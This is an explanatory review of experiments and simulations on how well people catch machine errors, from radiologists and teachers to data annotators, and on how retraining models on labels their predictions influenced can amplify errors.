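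In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information that the AI did not have, or both. The extra information made them more accurate on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. If one misleading shadow makes both the radiologist and the AI suspect a disease, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give cases to either a human or the AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI help.

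### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

People may defer to advice whoever gives it. To separate this from a bias towards machines, researchers label the same advice as coming from a machine or from a person. Sele and Chugunova found that participants were equally likely to change an estimate whether it came from an algorithm or another person. When they did change one, they moved the algorithm's about 0.9 percentiles less than the person's.

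In a military task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found no clear difference in how often people changed their answers after a recommendation supposedly from an AI or from a human analyst. This held for both 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The description of the adviser's training did affect the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was still being tested.

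The paper's main result is that cadets showed less automation bias than the public, switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds against 9.0%. The researchers counted only the easier rounds, where the participant could have verified the answer. But the denominators (516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public) match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and this error could not happen. Among rounds with wrong advice, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Neither pair of rates includes people who started with a wrong answer and kept it when the AI agreed, so the share of the AI's errors that became wrong decisions was higher.

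The figure for under-reliance is harder to use. Kahn and colleagues reported "algorithm aversion", or failure to follow correct advice, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Since the advice was correct in only about half of all rounds, this would mean people refused correct advice nine times out of ten. The count must include people who did not switch because they had already given the correct answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

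They suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. The cadets had more training in AI, but they also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The statistical adjustment for practice scores deals with part of this, but other differences between people who enter a military academy and people who answer an online survey could also explain the result.

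Labelling a mark as an AI's rather than a colleague's did make a difference in an experiment on school grades, but only for one kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had.

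A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points away from the fair mark. With the harsh proposal, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark when the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points away when it came from an AI. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, this distance was 22% larger under the AI label, although the simple averages differ by only about 14%. With the lenient proposal, teachers' marks were 1.9 points away for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

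Teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was too strict. They also left a larger error when the proposed grade was too lenient than when it was too harsh, regardless of who had supposedly proposed it. Perhaps they were reluctant to give a weak student a 2. A reviewer who is reluctant in this way lets through mainly one kind of error, and repeated errors do more harm in retraining than scattered ones.

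Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers see a strict AI as competent and therefore leave its marks unchanged. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the AI's ability only after entering their own mark, and on average they rated it below a colleague's. The experiment also included only wrong proposed marks, so it cannot show whether the same teachers would have overridden correct ones.

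Across the three experiments, labeling advice as coming from a machine had either no clear effect or a modest one, so much of their apparent automation bias may be deference to any adviser who seems competent. Omission errors, however, did come from having an automated aid, as Skitka's comparison of students with and without one showed.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

An experiment can compare a person helped by a machine with the person alone, the machine alone, or whichever of those is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made the last comparison in a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

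*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) reports that people with AI help did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of scores). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and the loss was greatest in tasks that involved making decisions. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations gained where people alone were better than the AI alone, and lost where the AI was better.

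One would expect this pattern if people cannot reliably tell when the machine is wrong. A person who is better than the machine at a task can usually recognise its bad suggestions and benefit from the good ones. When the machine is better, most of the person's disagreements with it are mistakes. Machines have improved greatly since the experiments in the meta-analysis, so they are probably now better than the person more often.

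To show whether a doctor is a useful safeguard against an AI's errors, a study has to compare the doctor and AI together with the AI alone. A developer who says that AI makes doctors more accurate may be right, but that claim only compares doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. Average accuracy also isn't the only consideration, because some errors do far more harm than others. A reviewer who adds several trivial errors but prevents one fatal overdose is worth having, even though average accuracy falls.

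### What raises or lowers the correction rate

A reviewer misses an error either by not checking the output or by checking it and not seeing what is wrong. In the formula c = v × d, the chance of catching an error (c) is therefore the chance that the reviewer checks the output (v) times the chance that they see the error when they check (d).

**Difficulty of checking** affects both. The test-score forecasters had no separate evidence to check against, so d was close to zero and their overrides were largely guesses. Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft out of their analysis of automation bias because one of the three identifying features was hidden, which left people with less evidence to check against. Errors can remain even when checking is easy. The Greek teachers had the correct answers in front of them, and on average about half of the error remained in their marks.

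Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the model. The weight they gave it rose from 0.41 without a countdown to 0.48 with one. In each condition, they switched 19 times in 280 from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's estimate, but their estimates in those cases were 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* cites earlier studies in which people relied on automation less when time was short. A countdown on each image may also not have the same effect as a long list of waiting patients.

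Expertise helped the radiologists and the aneurysm readers, and pathologists with more years of practice relied less on the model. Other experts did no better than amateurs. DHInsights, a digital health publication, reported on experiments in which an AI classified patients by their sensitivity to a treatment and doctors judged how well it worked for them. In one, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, and the doctors did not notice. An earlier study by the same researchers found much the same with lay people. Among the Greek teachers, the extra deference to a harsh AI was clearest in those with higher degrees and more confidence with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Expertise may protect a reviewer only when it includes practice at reading the particular kind of evidence, which a radiologist has for mammograms and a doctor may not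 have for recovery statistics.

**Earlier reliability** can lower v. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who check less as a machine improves are not necessarily careless, because each check finds fewer errors and takes just as long. The ten right suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment may have lowered v, but Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison group that started with a mix of right and wrong ones.

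**Incentives** have done little in these experiments. Sele and Chugunova paid up to 15 Swiss francs for a prediction, depending on its accuracy, and the people who could adjust the estimates still made them worse. Paying people can make them check more often, but it doesn't give them the evidence they need to check. The pilots had that evidence, but being held accountable still made no measurable difference.

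Pathologists who had been confident in their unaided estimate relied somewhat less on the model. Seeing the model's estimate raised their confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and they relied on it more in the cases where they were most confident after seeing it. Because the machine's answer partly shapes a reviewer's confidence, that confidence is weak evidence that the answer is right.

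**The order of the steps** may also matter. Participants in the aircraft experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) describes the opposite order in a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see the prediction first, then press a button to validate or modify it. They never record a judgement of their own, and the prediction may act as an anchor.

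### What short experiments cannot show

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it would be in most systems a hospital or employer would buy. The aid in the flight simulator failed on 12% of events. In the mammogram experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, in the aircraft experiment half were, and in the grading experiment all of them were. People who see errors this often may become suspicious and check more. If so, they would correct a smaller share of the errors made by a machine that is wrong once in 100 cases than they did in these experiments.

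The cases are often unusual too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to study how radiologists respond to AI when cancer is common. In ordinary screening, the great majority of women are healthy. A radiologist who expects to find cancer in half the images has good reason to take an AI's mark seriously, but responding the same way in ordinary screening would send many healthy women for further tests.

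When researchers make up the wrong advice, they also determine how easy it is to spot. A real model tends to fail on particular kinds of images, and people may find those images hard too. If so, reviewers would catch a smaller share of its errors than of errors placed at random. The pathology experiment avoided this problem by using a real model, but the researchers did not control which errors the experts saw.

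Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how carefully reviewers check machines at work. Volunteers have less at stake and may take less care because no patient suffers if they accept a wrong mark, or they may take more care than a radiologist at the end of a shift because they know researchers are watching. The teachers graded one exercise each and the cadets identified ten aircraft, too few cases for them to learn a system's particular weaknesses or get bored with checking it. Researchers can detect those changes only by following reviewers over months.

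A more realistic error rate would also make an experiment much larger. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, a radiologist would have to read about 10,000 scans to encounter 100 errors, and researchers would need an independent answer for each scan. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, about 330 scans are enough.

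## Experiments on labels made with machine suggestions

Annotators label examples for training models. In pre-annotation, a machine fills in each label first, and an annotator confirms or changes it. The reviewed labels go straight into a data set, so experiments on pre-annotation show which machine errors would reach the next model.

### Checking emission figures in company reports

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* and described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The 2,784 participants, all living in the US, each looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen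 the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models make in this task.

The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether early impressions last. And half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. Everyone was scored on the same last seven tables, where four figures were incorrect and three were correct.

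The bonus and the first three figures made no clear difference. People who had to type in a value were more reluctant to mark figures as incorrect, so they missed more of the machine's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the two groups were about equally accurate after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes and other factors.

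A data set may even improve when people catch fewer of the machine's errors, if they also reject fewer of its right figures. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy stays level only if the share of right figures rejected falls by about four percentage points for every three-point fall in the share of errors caught. If the machine were wrong in 10% of cases and people behaved in the same way, these changes would add 0.3 wrong labels per 100 and remove 3.6. The labels would be better on average, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be the machine's own.

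The kind of error mattered far more than the extra step did. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. In one table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that took specialist knowledge to confirm. Each rate is based on very few tables, but the differences between the rates are large.

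A common remedy for careless labels is to have several people label each example and take the majority answer. If five people checked each figure independently, with the same chances of catching an error as these participants, a majority would catch 96% of the misspelt numbers but only 18% of the errors about accounting rules, because voting favours whichever answer most people give. The individual catch rate of 31% for accounting errors is also below the one-half that a retrained model generally needs to learn the right answer from labels like these.

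The finding about attitudes is less certain than the one about effort, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. They measured them a week before the experiment with six survey questions, which 1,230 of the participants answered. People with a negative view of AI were still more accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The paper plots the differences between groups but does not give their numerical values. The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who liked AI, and they are the closest match to the annotators a company would usually hire online.

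Everyone in the experiment worked with suggestions, so it can't show whether pre-annotation made the labels better or worse than unaided work. The evidence on that question comes from smaller studies, most of them older.

### Suggestions from the models of 2021

In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) had 54 online workers sort customers' questions to a phone company into 21 categories. Some workers saw the full list of categories. Others first saw the five that a model ranked as most likely, with their estimated probabilities. The workers who saw the model's suggestions were faster and 6% more accurate.

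Desmond and colleagues also compared a weak model, whose first choice was right 44% of the time, with a stronger one that was right 59%. Workers did about equally well with either, which the researchers took as a sign that people were unlikely to over-rely on the model. With only 54 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The five suggestions on screen included the right category in 86% of cases with the weak model and 94% with the strong one, so both shortlists were useful even when the first choice was wrong. Workers also had to pick a category themselves, which takes more thought than leaving a filled-in answer alone.

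Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, tested both a shortlist and true pre-annotation. They recruited 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them still in medical school, for about eight hours each. Participants were asked to mark every medical concept in hospital notes and link it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. For example, they were supposed to mark the letters "TNBC" and choose "triple-negative breast cancer".

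In the first stage, the software offered ten possible entries for each phrase the annotator marked. This cut the median time per label from six seconds to three, and people usually searched further when none of the ten was right. They were less careful when the researchers secretly removed a correct entry that the software would normally have offered, correctly marking and labelling only 53% of the affected concepts, compared with 76% for people who had the complete list or no list.

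In the second stage, most participants received notes in which the software had already marked and labelled some concepts. They accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions. The median participant left 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, so the correction rate was at most 83%, far higher than in most of the experiments on doctors described earlier. The share left unchanged ranged from 8% to 58% across participants and was unrelated to how well they had done in the first stage. Flags on low-confidence suggestions made no noticeable difference.

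The median participant accepted fewer than one in five wrong labels, but most of the people who saw one particular wrong label accepted it. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted the suggestion. Even when reviewers correct most wrong labels on average, they can therefore miss particular errors that would carry over into the next model.

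Concepts that the software had missed were a larger problem. People with suggestions found 58% of them, and people without suggestions found 74%. Only three people worked without suggestions at this stage, but Levy and colleagues also compared participants with their own earlier performance. On these concepts, those who now had suggestions did 12 percentage points worse than in the first stage, and those without them did 4 points better. In the exit survey, participants said that the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining concepts.

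### Fewer errors, but the same ones as the machine's

Levy and colleagues found that people with suggestions did slightly better overall, but missed more of the concepts that the software had also missed. The software had marked 76 of every 100 concepts. The median participant without suggestions found 89% of the concepts that the software had marked and labelled correctly, while people with suggestions accepted nearly all of these correct labels. If these rates are typical, people working alone miss about 15 concepts in 100, including about 6 that the software had missed, and people with suggestions miss about 11, including about 10 that the software had missed.

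The number of errors falls because the machine is good at the common, easy cases, which a tired person sometimes gets wrong. Most of the remaining errors are in cases where the machine is weak, because people check those less carefully. As with the mislabelled blood vessels, these repeated errors do more damage in retraining than scattered ones. If annotators overlook a concept wherever the software did, the next model learns to leave it out.

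*Bias in the Loop* cites a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot that found the same contrast when people labelled the grammatical role of words. Their errors were more systematic with pre-annotation and more random without it.

Shared errors also make agreement between annotators, a common measure of label quality, unreliable. Two people who label a text independently and reach the same answer are probably right. But if both have seen the same suggestion, they may agree only because both accepted it.

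### Covid-19 posts and suggestions that adapt

A German study shows how hard it can be to tell better labels from labels that merely match the machine's. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to judge whether tweets were unrelated to government measures against the pandemic or, if related, neutral, supportive or critical. A model trained on 200 tweets that four researchers had already labelled suggested labels.

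One group of students worked without suggestions. A second received suggestions from this fixed model. A third received the same suggestions in the first round, but in the second each student had a personal model, retrained on that student's labels after every ten tweets. Sixty of the expert-labelled tweets, mixed in with the new ones, served as a test. Agreement in the table is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

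| Group | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Agreement between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 74% | 68% | 0.48 |
| Fixed suggestions | 90% | 92% | 0.78 |
| Fixed, then updated suggestions | 84% | 82% | 0.65 |

Over both rounds, students with fixed suggestions were right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for those without suggestions. But the 60 test tweets were among the 200 used to build the model. The fixed suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time, although the model was only 68% accurate on tweets outside its training data. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%, higher than the group's 91%. The test therefore shows that people benefit from suggestions that are nearly always right, but it included too few wrong suggestions to show whether people correct them.

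With fixed suggestions, the students accepted 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become more trusting as they went on. They often corrected the model when it mistook an irrelevant tweet for a comment on government policy, an error that was easy for a person to spot. One such tweet was about the fashion model Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip. The new tweets had no expert labels, so the study has no correction rate for them.

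Overall, the group with updated suggestions was less accurate than the group with fixed ones (83% against 91%). Updating did not cause most of that gap, which already existed in the first round, when both groups had the same suggestions. The personal models were small feedback loops, in which a student who accepted an error trained the next model to repeat it. The acceptance rate did not rise on average, but it varied widely between students. One student accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, and the model of the student who accepted the most had changed little from the original. With six or seven students per group and at most 70 new labels for each personal model, the study was too small and short to rule out a slow drift.

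Agreement among the students who saw fixed suggestions reached 0.78, compared with 0.54 among the experts across all 200 tweets. The untrained students are unlikely to have understood the task better than the researchers who designed it, so their agreement probably came largely from seeing the same suggestions.

### Language models and questions of opinion

Language models can now suggest labels for many tasks without any task-specific training, which makes pre-annotation much cheaper to set up. Jacob Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that having non-experts check a language model's labels greatly reduced the need for experts when extracting emission figures from company documents. In another of his studies, on satellite images, language models offered large savings with little loss of quality, particularly when researchers used the model's estimate of its uncertainty.

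Other tasks, such as deciding whether a joke is offensive, have no right answer, and researchers may want to know how opinion divides. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would call a joke offensive if they judged it unaided. If a language model suggests "offensive" to all 100, and half of the other 40 go along with it, the data will show 80 people who found the joke offensive. One can't call any single label an error, so the correction rate has no meaning here, but the data misrepresent what people think. A model trained on them would learn that the joke is less controversial than it is.

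*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this drift on subjective tasks. Its 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 labels, with or without suggestions from language models. Annotators readily adopted the suggestions, and the distribution of labels moved towards the one the language model had proposed. Pre-annotation is usually meant to save time, but annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster. They did feel more confident in their answers.

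Unaided labels are an imperfect baseline for such comparisons because unaided annotators have biases too, though they do not all share those of a single model. In an earlier experiment on hate speech, Jacob Beck and his co-authors found that people labelled the same material differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. Annotators also became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful as the task went on.

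### When the test set is labelled in the same way

Engineers normally measure a model on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training. If annotators labelled the test set after seeing the model's suggestions, any errors they accepted count as right answers. The test set is then contaminated, and the model's score on it is the rate at which the annotators agreed with the model.

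The reviewer described earlier corrects 24 of a machine's 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and leaves everything else alone. The machine's outputs then match 97.6% of the resulting labels, although only 90% of them are correct. A perfect model would match only 92.4%, because it would disagree with the 76 wrong labels. An engineer who used this test to choose between the two models would keep the worse one. Retraining on the same kind of labels could also raise the score while the model's real accuracy stayed the same or fell.

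*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows how large the distortion can be. It scored language models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most examples of a label and is usually right when it applies that label. When the researchers used labels made with suggestions as the answer key, instead of labels from unaided annotators, F1 rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels, though the typical increase was smaller. Some annotators may have been persuaded by suggestions they found reasonable, and no answer key can prove them wrong on a matter of opinion. But the models had not changed, so none of the increase came from better performance.

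The German study avoided the most direct form of this problem because experts had labelled its test tweets without suggestions. Beck and colleagues also trained new models on each group's labels and tested them on the experts' tweets. The models trained on labels made with suggestions did better than those trained on unaided labels, which is evidence that suggestions can pass on expert knowledge to beginners. However, the suggestions came from a model trained on the same expert tweets, which gave the assisted groups an advantage they might not have on new material.

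### Annotators who consult a language model on their own

Some annotators seek out machine suggestions on their own. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise the abstracts of research papers. The researchers recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted the text, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

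In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate of language model use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use the models, and blocking copy and paste to make it harder, cut the rate by about half. The machine-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, so a buyer who judged only the quality of each summary would have had little reason to object. Summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained less of the essential information.

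These estimates are for writing tasks, which are slow to do by hand. Someone who only has to click on one of four labels saves less time by asking a chatbot, so the rate for simple labelling may be lower. Language models have also become much more capable and easier to use since 2023, so neither figure is a reliable guide to current practice. Raters who compare chatbot answers face the same temptation to use a chatbot, especially if they must justify their choices in writing.

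Annotators' secret use of a model is harder to deal with than pre-annotation because the data set's owner believes the labels are independent. It also weakens guarantees that depend on a supply of human labels. Under Taori and Hashimoto's formula, if a data set gains 500 human and 500 machine labels in each round, the added bias is at most twice δ, where δ is the small gap allowed between a model's bias and that of its training data. If a third of the supposedly human labels came from the same model, the limit would rise to three times δ, but the owner would still believe it was twice δ.

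## Simulations of models retrained on data they have influenced

Annotation experiments end when the labels are finished. To see what repeated retraining on such labels does, researchers would have to leave a flawed model in use for years, so they simulate the process instead. They take historical records with known outcomes and pretend a model was in use at the time. The model makes predictions for one batch of cases, a fixed rule changes some recorded outcomes to represent the effect of those predictions, and the researchers retrain the model on the altered records. They repeat these steps batch by batch and, ideally, test each new version on records they have not altered. A hospital using such a model could not run this test, because it would have only the altered records.

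The founding simulations in medicine come from Adam and colleagues (2020, 2022) and from Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). These simulations used small models that predict from tables of measurements, not the large models that now read scans or write notes.

### False alarms recorded as deaths

Adam and colleagues (2020) used data from 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of the patients died. Their models predicted death from 47 facts about each patient, such as heart rate and blood sugar.

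Labels change as in the palliative-care example described earlier. If the clinician believes a false prediction of death, the label changes from "survived" to "died". A missed death leaves the label unchanged, because the patient gets treatment and dies anyway. The simulated clinician believes each false prediction of death with probability γ, the trust parameter, so when γ is 1, every such prediction becomes a recorded death.

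Adam and colleagues initially set the alarm threshold so that the model flagged 20% of survivors, which is the false positive rate. After each update they reset the threshold to keep the rate at 20%, as a hospital with a limit on false alarms would, but they did so using the original training data together with the altered records. Under full trust, the false positive rate among unaltered test patients rose with each update.

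A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 new patients would survive without the model, and that the hospital resets the threshold using recent records alone. The model flags 180 of the 900, or 20%, and the records list all 180 as deaths. That leaves 720 recorded survivors. To flag 20% of them, the hospital lowers the threshold until the model flags another 144. If the model still ranks patients in the same order, it will flag 324 of the next 900 such patients, or 36%. The next two resets raise the rate to 49% and 59%, while the rate calculated from the hospital's records stays at 20%. In the simulation, the original training data slowed this process because their labels were still correct.

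AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it does not change in this calculation. The earlier run, in which AUC stayed stable while the false positive rate rose, used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements. With a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, AUC declined, and the updated model ended up worse than one left unchanged since 1997.

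In the calculation above, the hospital's other figures would be even more misleading than the AUC. Suppose that, of the 100 patients who would have died anyway, the model flags 60. Under full trust, the records then show a much better model than the hospital really has:

| Measure | Without the model's influence | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 1,000 patients | 100 | 280 |
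| Flagged patients who die | 25% | 100% |
| Survivors whom the model flagged | 20% | 0% |
| Deaths that the model flagged | 60% | 86% |

A hospital would notice if its death rate almost tripled, but a similar rise in the proportion of cases labelled "metastasis" in an annotation database might be mistaken for a real increase in tumours that year.

Adam and colleagues propose watching for a jump in the share of recorded positives that the model had flagged, which rose from 60% to 86% in this example. With 1,000 training cases, their statistical test detected the loop after 20 new cases when the initial false positive rate was 0.2, but took 440 when it was 0.05. With 100 training cases and an initial rate of 0.2, the test took 30 new cases, by which time the false positive rate had risen to 0.456.

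Hospitals often test a model before deployment in a silent trial, in which clinicians never see its predictions. Adam and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that such a trial cannot reveal error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions.

### When clinicians trust the model less

In the 2020 simulations, the false positive rate rose more slowly when simulated clinicians followed the model only some of the time, at trust levels from 0.5 to 0.9. Otherwise, they used their own judgement, which also produced false alarms. Varying the clinicians' own false positive rate between 1% and 20% made little difference, so most of the increase came from the model's errors.

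These levels of trust are plausible for reviewed labels. If reviewers let false alarms become labels as often as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment left wrong suggestions uncorrected, trust would be about 0.8 for inexperienced radiologists and 0.54 for very experienced ones.

Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who lose trust as the model gets worse. They set trust to 1 minus the previous version's false positive rate, so a rate of 0.2 gives trust of 0.8. This slowed the feedback loop for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It did not help with random forests.

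The difference arose because the simulated clinicians learned the false positive rate from the original training patients, whose labels were correct. XGBoost's threshold stayed fairly stable, so as the model deteriorated it raised more false alarms among those patients too, and trust fell. The random forest's threshold rose quickly to keep the false positive rate at 20% over the old and new records combined. This meant fewer false alarms among the original patients, so clinicians trusted the model more. A hospital that tests every update on the same old cases could misjudge its model in the same way.

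### Recent data or the whole record

In the 2020 paper, updating on recent data alone made the loop worse. The worst method was a small adjustment to the model based only on the latest batch, and full retraining on only the past year's data was also among the worst. The false positive rate rose least when the training set still included the original data. If 90% of patients would survive, a false positive rate of 0.2 with full trust makes 18% of the labels in a new batch wrong. Adding one correctly labelled old case for every new one halves that share to 9%.

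In 2022, Adam and colleagues compared frequent small updates with occasional large ones. Update frequency made no significant difference when they kept all past data, but frequent updates did more damage when they trained only on a sliding window of recent cases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, also reports that retraining on the full history is more robust where there are feedback loops.

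Older data may help partly for reasons unrelated to feedback. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, retrained models on records from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes, without letting the predictions change any labels. Models trained only on the latest batch had less stable AUCs and larger differences between social groups than models trained on the full history. Models trained on a random sample of past data, no larger than an average batch, did about as well as those trained on the full history, so the mix of periods seems to have mattered more than the amount of data.

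A model that is never updated can also perform worse than one that is. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, an updated random forest outperformed the one frozen in 1997 as long as its labels stayed correct. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a 2026 study of ordinary changes over time, found a similar benefit from updating a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. From 2018 to 2023, a frozen model had a mean AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months. A hospital therefore needs to know whether its model has influenced the labels before it can tell whether retraining will help.

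### Why random corrections helped

The 2022 paper adds records of people's incomes and credit risk to the intensive-care data and compares logistic regression with four neural networks of increasing size. In most runs, every false alarm became a positive label.

The choice of threshold affected how well the model performed after repeated updates. Setting it to maximise F1 on the intensive-care data gave a false positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues instead suggest that doctors decide the lowest F1 they would accept, and engineers then choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms that meets this minimum. This gave a rate of 0.09. The model scored slightly worse at first but better on average after a few years of updates.

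Larger networks deteriorated faster when the initial false positive rate was 0.2, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. At 0.1, size made no clear difference. Without feedback, the largest network eventually beat logistic regression. Two standard ways of restraining a network, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), also slowed the deterioration. The largest network had fewer than half a million weights, so the results may not apply to current large models.

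The most useful result for human review is the earlier comparison between random corrections and a higher threshold. A network that started with a false positive rate of 0.2 and had half of its false alarms corrected at random kept a considerably higher AUC than one that started with a rate of 0.1 and had none corrected.

Suppose that 40% of the patients with the highest scores actually die. With the higher threshold, the model still flags all of these patients, so the records also list the other 60% as deaths, and the next model learns that such patients always die. If reviewers correct half of the false alarms at random, the records list 70% as deaths, which is still too high, but the next model learns that some of these patients survive.

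A hospital with time to check only half of its alarms may protect the next model better by choosing them at random than by checking only those the model is least sure about. Checking only the uncertain alarms resembles raising the threshold, because the confident errors stay in the data. The evidence comes from one network and one data set, and every simulated correction was right. If reviewers found only 80% of the errors they checked, checking a random half of the alarms would leave 60% of the false ones uncorrected. Random checks may also be worse for current patients if the uncertain alarms include more errors.

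### Removing altered records

Engineers could also try to remove the altered records before retraining. In the 2020 simulations, the best possible method was to remove exactly the cases whose labels had changed, but a real hospital could not identify those cases. Removing every new case that the model had predicted as positive came closest. Randomly removing enough positive cases to bring their share back to its original level did nearly as well.

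Removing the flagged cases with the lowest scores did worse than removing positive cases at random. This method assumes that the lowest-scoring alarms are the most likely to be false, so it works only if the model's confidence is accurate and the patient population has not changed. It also leaves false alarms with high scores in the data.

A drawback of removing all positive predictions is that the next model can learn only from new deaths its predecessor failed to predict. Adam and colleagues note that the method improved AUC even without a feedback loop, so removing altered labels does not fully explain its success.

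The 2022 paper tested more elaborate methods, including two that estimate whether each record helps or harms the model's performance. On the credit data, none of the methods did better than chance at detecting labels changed by error amplification. On the income data, the methods could detect labels changed at random but had more difficulty with labels changed by the model's errors. Such labels are harder to find because they follow the model's pattern of mistakes.

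Removing all positive predictions again worked best on the intensive-care data. A less demanding method, which economists developed for survey answers that may be false, allows for some positive labels being wrong. If the false positive rate is 20%, it treats a score of 0.5 as 0.6 during training, so training pushes the model's scores for positive cases towards 1 less strongly. This made the model more stable on both data sets tested, but engineers need to know the false positive rate, which the feedback loop can change.

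A model sometimes recovers without any of these remedies. Adam and colleagues also ran the loop on simple artificial data, starting with 100 training cases and adding 1,000 more. Performance fell at first but recovered as correct labels accumulated, because this task needed few examples.

### Correct predictions that alter the record

Vaid and colleagues criticised the 2020 simulations for assuming that clinicians rigidly follow wrong predictions. They instead simulated outcome contamination, in which a model correctly predicts a death, staff act on the warning and the patient survives.

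The researchers divided intensive-care records from the Boston hospital into ten periods. A model trained on one period made predictions for patients in the next, with its threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. In the mildest version of the simulation, 5% of the model's correct predictions of death led to treatment that saved the patient.

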